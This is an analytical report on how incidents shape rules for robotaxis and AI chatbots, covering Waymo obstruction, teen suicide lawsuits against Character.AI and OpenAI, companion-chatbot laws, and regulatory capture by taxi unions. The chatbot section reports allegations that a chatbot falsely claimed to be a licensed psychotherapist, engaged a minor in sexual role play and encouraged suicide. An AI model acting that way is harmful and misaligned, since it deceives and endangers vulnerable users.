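San Francisco's complaints in 2026 were mostly about obstruction. A power cut in December 2025 had stranded a number of Waymos in the streets. At a hearing in March, Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, said that when robotaxis travel in a line and the first one gets confused, the rest "turn into paperweights". On 4 July, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

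Lurie had been one of Waymo's most useful allies in local politics and had let its cars onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars. Within weeks of the gridlock, he wrote to the state's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". His letter, which like Fielder's resolution was not binding, asked that companies prove they can handle large crowds and changing traffic before they deploy.

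His proposal might not have prevented the gridlock. Waymo replied that it had successfully served the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches, but a company could pass a test modelled on a football crowd and still fail when tens of thousands of people leave a waterfront at once after dark. To catch that failure, regulators would have to anticipate such an event and design a test that resembles it.

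On 28 July Lurie stood beside Representative Mullin at a San Francisco fire station to announce the federal bill. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, reports that the bill's standards would keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes and backing up intersections. The backed-up intersections come closest to what happened on 4 July, when cars stalled because they had run into a situation their software could not handle. A standard against blocking intersections would help mainly by giving regulators grounds to penalise the company, which would then have more reason to prepare. By the autumn the bill was still a proposal.

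San Diego went further than San Francisco on 14 September 2026, when its city council voted unanimously to urge state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). The vote did not change who issues the permits. Two council members had planned to appear with transportation workers and labour leaders beforehand (KPBS, *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles*, 2026). But *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) also linked the vote to safety, because robotaxis had impeded first responders. Local transport officials repeated the demand in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

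Repeated obstruction by robotaxis has led to binding rules in Texas and, once, in California. In 2024, after a series of conflicts between robotaxis and San Francisco's firefighters, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1777. From July 2026, the law lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and it requires companies to move their cars away from an emergency when officials tell them to. Texas tightened its rules for the same reason. These laws took much longer to pass than a permit suspension takes to impose, and they apply to every company.

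### What the binding responses have in common

The table lists the main cases. Each delay starts at the incident or, where noted, at the first incident in a series.

| Case | Harm | Binding response | Would it have prevented the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | One death | Arizona suspended testing after 8 days | Yes |
| Cruise, 2023 | Serious injuries | DMV suspended permits after 22 days | The dragging, but not the first collision |
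| Xiaomi, 2025 | Three deaths | Limits on advertising and updates after 18 days | Doubtful |
| KitKat, 2025 | Death of a cat | None | No rule to test |
| School buses, from 2025 | No reported collisions | Recall about three months after the first Atlanta case | Violations continued |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | Minor injuries | None, but two federal investigations | No rule to test |
| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Delays | None | No rule to test |
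| Freeway closure, November 2026 | No injuries | DMV banned Waymo from freeways after 6 days | Yes |

Severity partly predicts what followed each incident. Both fatal cases led to official action within three weeks. Severity predicts very little among the nonfatal cases, since a collision with a child brought no restriction, while an incident at a construction site where nobody was hurt brought the ban. The construction site incident was also better evidence of a defect than the collision, because three cars made the same mistake in one night.

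Novelty seems to affect how much attention an incident gets more than whether it changes the rules. The death in Tempe was the first of its kind and led to a suspension, but there is no way to tell whether that was because it was new or because someone died. By November 2026, Waymo's problem with construction zones was an old one, and the DMV acted for that reason.

The effect of concealment is harder to judge because only Cruise was accused of it. The DMV might have suspended Cruise for the dragging alone, but it listed the missing information as a separate ground, and three other authorities later penalized Cruise for its reporting. Concealment should also matter a great deal to a regulator that depends on companies for its evidence, because once it catches a company leaving out the worst part of one crash, it can no longer rely on that company's accounts of other crashes, including those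 that looked harmless.

Repetition is the best of the four predictors, but some kinds bring a response faster than others. Blocked streets led to letters, hearings and eventually some statutes. Repeated violations of a specific traffic law led to recalls within months, and the freeway ban came six days after cars repeated an error that the company had supposedly corrected. A car stalled on a holiday evening is a nuisance with many possible causes, but an agency can easily explain that a car has a defect if it drives past a closure after a recall for doing so.

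One objection to this reading is that regulators could punish a company for the size of its fleet. Waymo's fleet is much larger than Cruise's was, so its cars will repeat almost any error more often, and none of the counts includes how many buses or closed ramps the cars handled correctly. The failed recalls weaken this objection, because Waymo itself had told NHTSA that its software needed correcting.

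The cases also differ in who was able to respond. Arizona's governor, China's ministry and California's DMV could act at once under powers they already had. Fielder, Lurie and the San Diego council could not, and neither could Mullin without a majority in Congress. KitKat's death might have led to a quick, binding response in a state where cities issue the permits. When Newsom vetoed a bill on self-driving trucks in 2023, he wrote that existing law already gave the state sufficient authority.

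Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, and all eight were chosen because they attracted attention. A fairer test would start with every collision and violation reported to the DMV, including the hundreds that no newspaper covered, and check which ones led to a permit change. So far, the strongest responses have not come where organised labour was most publicly involved. Union officials stood beside politicians after KitKat's death, and labour leaders were due to do the same before San Diego's vote, but both campaigns ended in requests. The suspension of Cruise and the freeway ban both rested on faults that the DMV could describe without referring to jobs.

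## Chatbots: from individual deaths to new laws

No American agency can suspend a chatbot the way California's DMV suspended Cruise. When two teenagers died by suicide after months of talking with chatbots, their parents sued and then turned to Congress.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. That autumn his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She later told senators that the chatbot had engaged her son in sexual role play and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, it never told him to seek help from a person. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official hearing record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), contains her testimony.

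Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if the maker was not careless (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). They allege that ChatGPT helped him explore suicide and became his "suicide coach", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the same hearing, where his father Matthew also testified.

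Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death. The Raines' case is still in the courts.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues; Character.AI announces new safety measures the same week |
| January 2025 | Legislators introduce companion-chatbot bills in New York and California |
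| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| 9 May 2025 | New York enacts its law |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue; OpenAI publishes plans for better safeguards the same day |
| 16 September 2025 | Parents testify in the Senate |
| 13 October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of distress |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators introduce the GUARD Act |
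| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

Both state bills were already before the legislatures when Adam Raine died, so his death did not prompt either one. AGORA, a database of AI laws, dates New York's proposal to 22 January (*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025) and California's to 30 January (*California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025). Garcia's lawsuit is more likely to have prompted them, since it came about three months before the proposals. The Raine case may still have helped SB 243 through its last weeks in the legislature.

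The lawsuits probably also hastened the companies' safety changes. OpenAI said it published its August post when it did partly because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. A week later the company set out a 120-day plan that included sending some sensitive conversations to models that follow safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). OpenAI said work was already under way, so the suit may have affected the timing of the changes more than their substance.

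At the September hearing the subcommittee's chair, Senator Josh Hawley, said the companies were doing nothing about such deaths. He was exaggerating, since OpenAI had announced changes, but many of them were still promises. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that parental controls would arrive by the end of the month and that the company was building a system to predict whether a user was under 18 (NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*).

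Recalling earlier unanimous votes on children's online safety, Senator Richard Durbin said that after parents testified to the committee, "what was an issue far away came close to home". Parents stood with Hawley when he introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). They also watched the Judiciary Committee approve it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). At the end of June, the full Senate had not yet voted on it.

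### What the laws require

California's law has applied since January 2026 and New York's since 5 November 2025. The table compares them with the version of the GUARD Act that the committee reported in May 2026.

| | California, SB 243 | New York | GUARD Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; always for known minors, who also get a reminder and a suggested break every three hours | To every user, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | At the start of every conversation, for all public chatbots |
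| Crisis referral | Yes, under a published protocol | Yes | No |
| Age limits | No ban; a warning about suitability, and limits on sexual content for known minors | None | Adults only for AI companions, after an age check |
| Reporting | Yearly, from July 2027 | None | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | US attorney general, up to $250,000 per violation; states can seek court orders |

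The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT has many other uses, so the law probably covers it.

New York's definition is narrower. To qualify as a companion, a system must remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT, even though it is the product in the Raine case.

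The GUARD Act became narrower in committee, where senators clearly bargained over the text even though parents were in the room. According to the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), the original required an age check for every chatbot user and a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot was not human. The committee kept the age check only for AI companions and dropped the 30-minute reminder. It also revised a proposed crime, which first covered chatbots that encourage anyone to attempt suicide and later covered those that solicit, induce or coerce minors to do so. The maximum fine rose from $100,000 to $250,000. Both versions require that the company knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it.

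### Would the duties have prevented the deaths?

Of these measures, disclosure is the least likely to have prevented the deaths. The *New York Times* reported in October 2024 that Character.AI already displayed a notice above its chats that everything the characters said was made up, and that Sewell knew he was not talking to a real person. The dispute over Adam Raine's death is also not about whether he mistook ChatGPT for a human.

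Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has a better argument for repeating the notice. People know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, he told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*), and an interruption may keep an attachment from forming. But the three-hour interval seems too long for this. Garcia cited public reports that Character.AI users average a little over two hours a day on it, and someone who spent that time in one sitting would not reach the reminder.

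Crisis referral does better, at least in Sewell's case. Garcia says her son told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts and got no referral. If she is right, a working protocol would have changed that conversation, though nobody can know whether he would have called a crisis line.

The two sides in Adam Raine's case disagree about whether ChatGPT referred him to help. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT refers people in the United States to the national crisis line, but Matthew Raine testified that this did not happen for his son. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. A referral duty might have helped if the family is right, but if the company is right, he received what the duty requires many times over and it did not prevent his death.

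SB 243 goes somewhat further than requiring referral, because the protocol must aim to prevent the chatbot from producing any suicide or self-harm content. This is closer to the Raines' main complaint, which is about what ChatGPT wrote. But a company can have a protocol that fails. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind that worried parents describe. New York's law requires only reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal statements.

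An age limit is the duty most likely to have helped Sewell Setzer. If the GUARD Act had been in force and its age check had worked, he could not have used a companion on Character.AI at 14, though he might have found another app or borrowed an adult's account. The limit would have applied to Adam Raine only if ChatGPT counted as an "AI companion" under the bill. The definition includes chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and respond to a user's emotional disclosures, which could describe ChatGPT in some conversations but not others. California's protections for minors apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, so companies have little reason to check users' ages.

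Reporting could not have prevented either death directly, because a company sends its figures to the state after the year is over. Its purpose is to reveal problems in time to protect other people, and SB 243's main figure is badly chosen for this. From July 2027, each operator must report how many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous year. A chatbot that fails to recognise suicidal users will make fewer referrals, so a low number could mean that few users were in danger or that the chatbot missed them.

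An earlier version of the bill would have required more useful data. According to a California Legislature analysis, operators would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and an independent third party would have audited them regularly. A later analysis notes that amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and that some supporters withdrew. Legislators removed the provisions that would have produced the best evidence even though Garcia's lawsuit had already drawn national attention and public sympathy.

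### What OpenAI's figures measure

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI said the same month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 per cent would be about 1.2 million people.

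That number measures how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Many of them would have had the same thoughts without it. In a federal survey for 2023, about 5 per cent of American adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one covers a week and the other a year, and many people never tell a chatbot what they are thinking. Still, any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users.

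OpenAI also warns that its detection produces false positives. These can greatly distort estimates of something rare. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 1,000 are planning suicide. A detector catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, which adds 999 people. It therefore flags 1,899 users, or 0.19 per cent, when the true share is 0.1 per cent, and more than half of those flagged were not planning suicide.

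The estimate also leaves out what ChatGPT replied and what the person did next. OpenAI separately estimates that, after an update to its GPT-5 model, responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about self-harm and suicide became 65 per cent less common. But it did not publish the rate before the update, so readers cannot tell how many bad responses remained. The reduction could be a fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent, which would have very different consequences for 1.2 million people.

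OpenAI tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 91 per cent of the responses met standards the company had written, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to cause failures, so the remaining 9 per cent does not measure how often real suicidal users get a bad answer. The company also ran the tests and selected the results to publish. Outside clinicians rated some of the responses and found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers about self-harm and suicide from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Across the subjects tested, the clinicians agreed with one another between 71 and 77 per cent of the time.

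Lawsuits are no better as a measure of harm. Suicide kills roughly 9 people in 100,000 worldwide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots changed the risk by 1 per cent, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. A few dozen lawsuits cannot show even whether chatbots raise or lower the risk, because the families of people whom a chatbot helped to stay alive have nothing to sue over.

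### What the trials found

Randomised trials can show cause and effect, and some have had encouraging results. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression, considerably more than among those on the waiting list. However, people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, so expectation may explain part of the difference. The researchers also monitored the conversations and intervened when something looked unsafe, whereas a teenager using an app alone at night has no such supervision.

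The evidence on companionship is less clear. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to another person. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. Participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less. But they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial could not show what would have happened without one.

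These trials studied adults and were far too small to measure an effect on suicide. At the American suicide rate of about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, researchers would expect about one death in total across a hundred four-week trials of 1,000 people each. A population study would have to compare very large groups of similar people who used chatbots heavily, lightly or not at all, and link the usage data, which the companies hold, to health records.

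### The case against the laws and the case for them

Critics argue that legislators are responding to a few terrible stories while ignoring everyone whom chatbots help. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika and reported in 2024 that 3 per cent said it had halted their suicidal thinking. Their accounts are also anecdotes, and the survey had no comparison group. But a legislator who takes the parents' accounts seriously has no good reason to dismiss these 30 students. If a law drives such people away from a chatbot, and some of them have nobody else to talk to, it could lead to deaths that no one will connect with the law.

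The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include technology companies, has made the most detailed case. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, warns of "moral panic" and objects that many bills copy age checks and bans from social media law. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that the federal bill would deprive minors of chatbots that can act as tutors, coaches or therapists, and would leave parents no say. Everyone with an account on a companion service, adults included, would have to prove their age to keep using it.

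Supporters reply that legislators could not have waited for better data. OpenAI published its estimates 20 months after Sewell Setzer died, and two weeks after California enacted its law. Outsiders also had trouble producing their own evidence. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that tests AI products for children's safety, told senators that platforms' terms of service create legal uncertainty for independent testers (Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*). On this view, it is unreasonable for an industry to withhold data on overall use and then complain that its critics can cite only individual cases of harm.

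Supporters can also point out that a single conversation may reveal a design decision that affects every user, just as one robotaxi at a closed ramp can reveal a fault in the whole fleet. Such a decision can be understood without statistics on how often harm occurs. The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. A mother who testified as Jane Doe said that the Apple store listed Character.AI as suitable from age 12 when her son downloaded it. He later began to harm himself.

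Lawsuits brought out some of these facts, but they are an unreliable way to get information. Garcia said she learned through her case about further statements her son had made shortly before he died. But Doe testified that Character.AI had forced her into private arbitration under terms her son supposedly accepted at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100. A settlement can also end a case before the public sees the company's documents.

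The critics are right that nobody has shown that chatbots raise the suicide rate, but this objection is much stronger against some duties than others. A crisis referral keeps no one from using a chatbot and does little harm if it is unnecessary. A ban on minors takes away whatever benefits they get, so it needs evidence that companions harm them on balance, and neither the two deaths nor the trials of adults provide it. The critics' preferred remedy also has a gap, because Doe had set parental controls and screen-time limits on her son's phone and still did not know what the chatbot was telling him. Controls built into the chatbot might have worked better.

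### The states sue OpenAI

By late 2026 the litigation involved far more than two families. In January a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines' (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 on 1 December. One is on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that conversations with ChatGPT had persuaded his son he was bound to suffer. The increase might reflect more harm, but publicity and specialised law firms also bring more families to court.

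On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share the same outside lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The complaints mention suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. They also cover matters that have little to do with a teenager's death, such as poor tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

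States that sue over deceptive advertising avoid the hardest part of the families' wrongful-death cases, which is proving that the chatbot caused the death. They generally have to show only that the company's claims were misleading. They can cite the deaths as examples of what the company should have disclosed, and they can demand internal records without establishing why any one person died.

The states had recent experience of such cases, and Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The coalition against OpenAI is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and all its members except Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The partisan divide is sharper than in the Senate, where members of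 both parties backed the GUARD Act. OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants policies for all AI companies. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August, two months after Florida sued and two months before the other eight states did.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). The lawsuits may have contributed, but so may the company's decision to shut teenagers out of its main product and its competition with far richer companies.

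Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, and the people who brought them have to seek payment alongside other creditors. A buyer can often acquire the business without its old liabilities. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered just over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that an investment fund had set up the winning company only that November.

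The new owner would have to follow SB 243 and New York's law like any other operator. It is less certain what would happen to users' years of intimate conversations. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions to protect users' data, but the draft sale contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The company has said that under-18s' accounts and data will not pass to the buyer. The bankruptcy court set a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December and could still write the states' conditions into its order.

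## How drivers and established companies gain from new rules

A rule that keeps robotaxis out of a city can be worth a year's income to a taxi driver, while someone who might have taken a cheaper ride loses only a few dollars. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people in the passengers' position usually stay silent. Anyone who campaigns spends their own time and money, but everyone affected shares the benefit, including people who did nothing. Campaigning is therefore worthwhile only for someone whose own share of the benefit exceeds what they put in.

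Suppose a rule costs a million passengers $10 a year each and earns five taxi companies an extra $1.6 million each. The passengers lose $10 million and the companies gain $8 million, so the city as a whole is worse off. But any one of the companies would profit from a successful $200,000 lobbying campaign even if it paid the whole bill, while few passengers would spend an evening at a hearing to save $10.

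New York City licenses close to 180,000 drivers, and each could leave the campaigning to the rest. Olson argued that large groups can still lobby when people have already joined them for another reason. Drivers join a union for help with pay or a dispute, and the union can then use its staff and dues in politics. This is no reason to expect drivers to beat Waymo, since a single company that would collect all the profit has even less trouble organising. But future passengers have no similar reason to join a group, so they will have little say.

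George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want to be regulated, because the state can keep out new competitors or hold back a substitute. He tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The public reason for the limits was damage to roads, and states with better roads did allow heavier trucks. But limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances on which trucks were not yet serious rivals. The rules seem to have served both a real public purpose and the interests of well-placed groups. Such groups do not always win. Congress deregulated trucking in 1980 over the objections of the trucking companies and the Teamsters.

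In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how people with a moral cause and people with a private interest can support the same rule. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, while the bootleggers had money and a reason to persist after public interest faded, and the two groups never had to meet. After an AI incident, a bereaved family or a road safety group may play the Baptists' role and a rival company the bootleggers'. Drivers fit the comparison less well because they say openly that they are defending their jobs.

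### Signs that an incident served protection

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but four facts about a measure help to show whether incumbents used an incident to get protection. Each of them also has an innocent explanation:

- **The demand is older than the incident.** Incumbents may have wanted the rule all along and waited for a reason. But good safety proposals also wait years for a policy window.
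- **The remedy fails the counterfactual test.** Its backers may want the rule for something else. They may also have misunderstood the cause, or be worried about a different danger.
- **Incumbents escape equal duties.** A rule that binds only newcomers looks protective, unless the newcomers' product carries a risk that the older one does not.
- **Incumbents drafted or financed the measure.** They gain from it, but they may also know the work and its dangers better than anyone else.

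None of these facts alone proves a motive. A measure that shows all four would be hard to explain on safety grounds. Its backers could still sincerely believe in it, because people usually find it easy to believe that a rule that benefits them is also good for the public.

### The taxi industry's list of crimes

Taxi companies used incidents this way long before robotaxis. In the 2010s the Taxicab, Limousine & Paratransit Association, their American trade group, ran a campaign against Uber and Lyft called "Who's Driving You?" Its website kept a running list of assaults, deaths and other incidents linked to the two companies' drivers, and the campaign called for fingerprint-based background checks.

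A list of incidents like this doesn't show how many trips were taken or how often similar incidents happened in taxis. In its first American safety report, published in 2019, Uber counted 3,045 reported sexual assaults in 2018 over about 1.3 billion trips, or 2.3 per million trips. Passengers were the accused in nearly half of the reports for 2017 and 2018. There were no comparable national figures for taxis, so nobody could say whether passengers were safer in them.

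The campaign clearly shows two of the signs. The trade association paid for it, and taxi companies had opposed ride-hailing on economic grounds from the start. But many cities already fingerprinted taxi drivers, so the association was asking for equal duties, not an exemption. The counterfactual test gives a mixed result. Prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles said in 2015 that Uber's checks had missed 25 drivers with criminal records, including one for murder, and fingerprint checks might have caught some of them. But an Uber driver who shot and killed six people in Kalamazoo, Michigan, in 2016 had no criminal record for a check to find.

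Incidents did not guarantee the taxi industry a victory either. Voters in Austin kept the city's fingerprint rule in May 2016, although Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million opposing it. Both companies left the city, then returned a year later after the Texas legislature overrode the rule.

New York City Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on ride-hailing cars in 2015 but dropped it after Uber campaigned against it. In August 2018, after at least six taxi and hired-car drivers had died by suicide within months, the city council stopped issuing most new licences for hired cars. The cap was openly meant to protect drivers' incomes. It is doubtful that a cap would have saved any of the drivers who died, because some were in debt for taxi permits they had bought at prices a cap could not restore.

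### New York

Uber has since become an incumbent too. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting towns and cities outside New York City opt into robotaxi pilots. The state would set the terms and charge each company $1 million. According to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026), the groups that welcomed the plan's withdrawal on 19 February included the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports and which backs a bill to ban robotaxis. This does not show that Uber asked for the withdrawal, and Uber's interests are mixed because it partners with Waymo in other places.

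The governor's office gave a political reason. "The support was not there to advance this proposal," a spokesperson said, according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026). Taxi and rideshare drivers, unions and transit workers had opposed the plan (Fortune, 2026), and some street safety advocates were sceptical. A Waymo had hit the child in Santa Monica less than four weeks earlier, so opponents had a recent incident to cite, but the governor's office did not mention it.

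Waymo had been testing eight cars in New York City since August 2025, each with a specialist at the wheel, and reported no collisions. Its permits lapsed on 31 March 2026. A city transportation department spokesperson said that public safety was the department's top priority and that policy on such cars "will center workers and their well-being", according to THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026). The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had once joined taxi workers on a hunger strike for debt relief, and Route Fifty's *Could self-driving cars be on a collision course with Zohran Mamdani?* (2025) had predicted months earlier that he would be wary of robotaxis.

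The taxi lobby does not fully explain Waymo's defeat in New York City, though Popa (2026) names it as the reason in *New York City has defeated Waymo*. Waymo's state permit also expired, and the company was hoping the state budget would renew it. Without that permit, the city could not have let testing continue even if Mamdani had wanted it to.

The Transport Workers Union, which represents subway and bus workers, called the lapse a victory. Its president, John Samuelsen, argued that Waymos had blocked first responders, endangered children around school buses and stopped working during San Francisco's power cut. These incidents all happened elsewhere, and the union's opposition to automation long predated them. Samuelsen recalled that people in the 1960s thought fully automated subway trains were inevitable, and credited the union with keeping two-person crews on trains ever since. The union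 would very probably have opposed robotaxis even without these incidents.

The city's rules also depend on how a company describes its product. Tesla began driving its Cybercabs in New York in 2026 with a person in the driver's seat, as Waymo had done. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that Tesla needed no permit because the city does not class its supervised system as autonomous. This distinction did not come from the taxi industry, but it meant that Waymo needed permission from two agencies while Tesla needed none.

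The dispute also extended to safety statistics. In July 2026 a Hunter College research team led by Sam Schwartz, a former traffic commissioner and taxi driver, reported that Waymos were less safe than New York's taxis and other hired cars. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the team retracted its findings after Waymo pointed out serious errors. The corrected version found that Waymo had 62 per cent fewer crashes with an injury than the city's hired cars, and 87 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo has never run a driverless service in New York, so its figures must come from different, probably easier, streets. But the comparison is with professional drivers, who crash less often per mile than ordinary drivers, which makes the result more impressive.

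### Massachusetts

In spring 2026 Eric Paley, the economic development secretary of Massachusetts, suggested legalising driverless ride services through a bill meant to attract investment. Union leaders met him in April and May and rejected the idea, saying it could cost union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport (Bennett, 2026, *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*). Governor Healey's administration left it out of the bill, and neither chamber of the legislature added it.

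The drivers had just become much better organised. In May the state certified a union for nearly 70,000 Uber and Lyft drivers, the first of its kind in the country. Healey, who was up for re-election, celebrated with them on the State House steps while a union member behind her held a "Waymo Keep Out" sign, MASSterList reported. This fits Olson's account of large groups, because drivers formed the union to bargain with Uber and Lyft and could then use it against Waymo. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School calling unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

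Neither account of the decision mentions a crash. When asked about the sign, though, Healey mentioned public safety and the weather, and she may have had incidents elsewhere in mind. She may also have been following the voters. In a poll by Workbench Strategy that the Transport Workers Union publicised, 73 per cent of Massachusetts voters opposed driverless cars in the state. Politicians who give in to a union on an issue like this may also be responding to public opinion.

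The Teamsters also want a Massachusetts law requiring a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. Their bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025), dates from 17 January 2025. That was after the Uber and Cruise crashes but before the school bus violations in Atlanta and Austin, KitKat's death and the Santa Monica collision. Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025) reports that Teamsters drivers presented the bill to legislators as a safety measure in October 2025, and that one said a driver who sees a ball roll into the street knows a child may follow.

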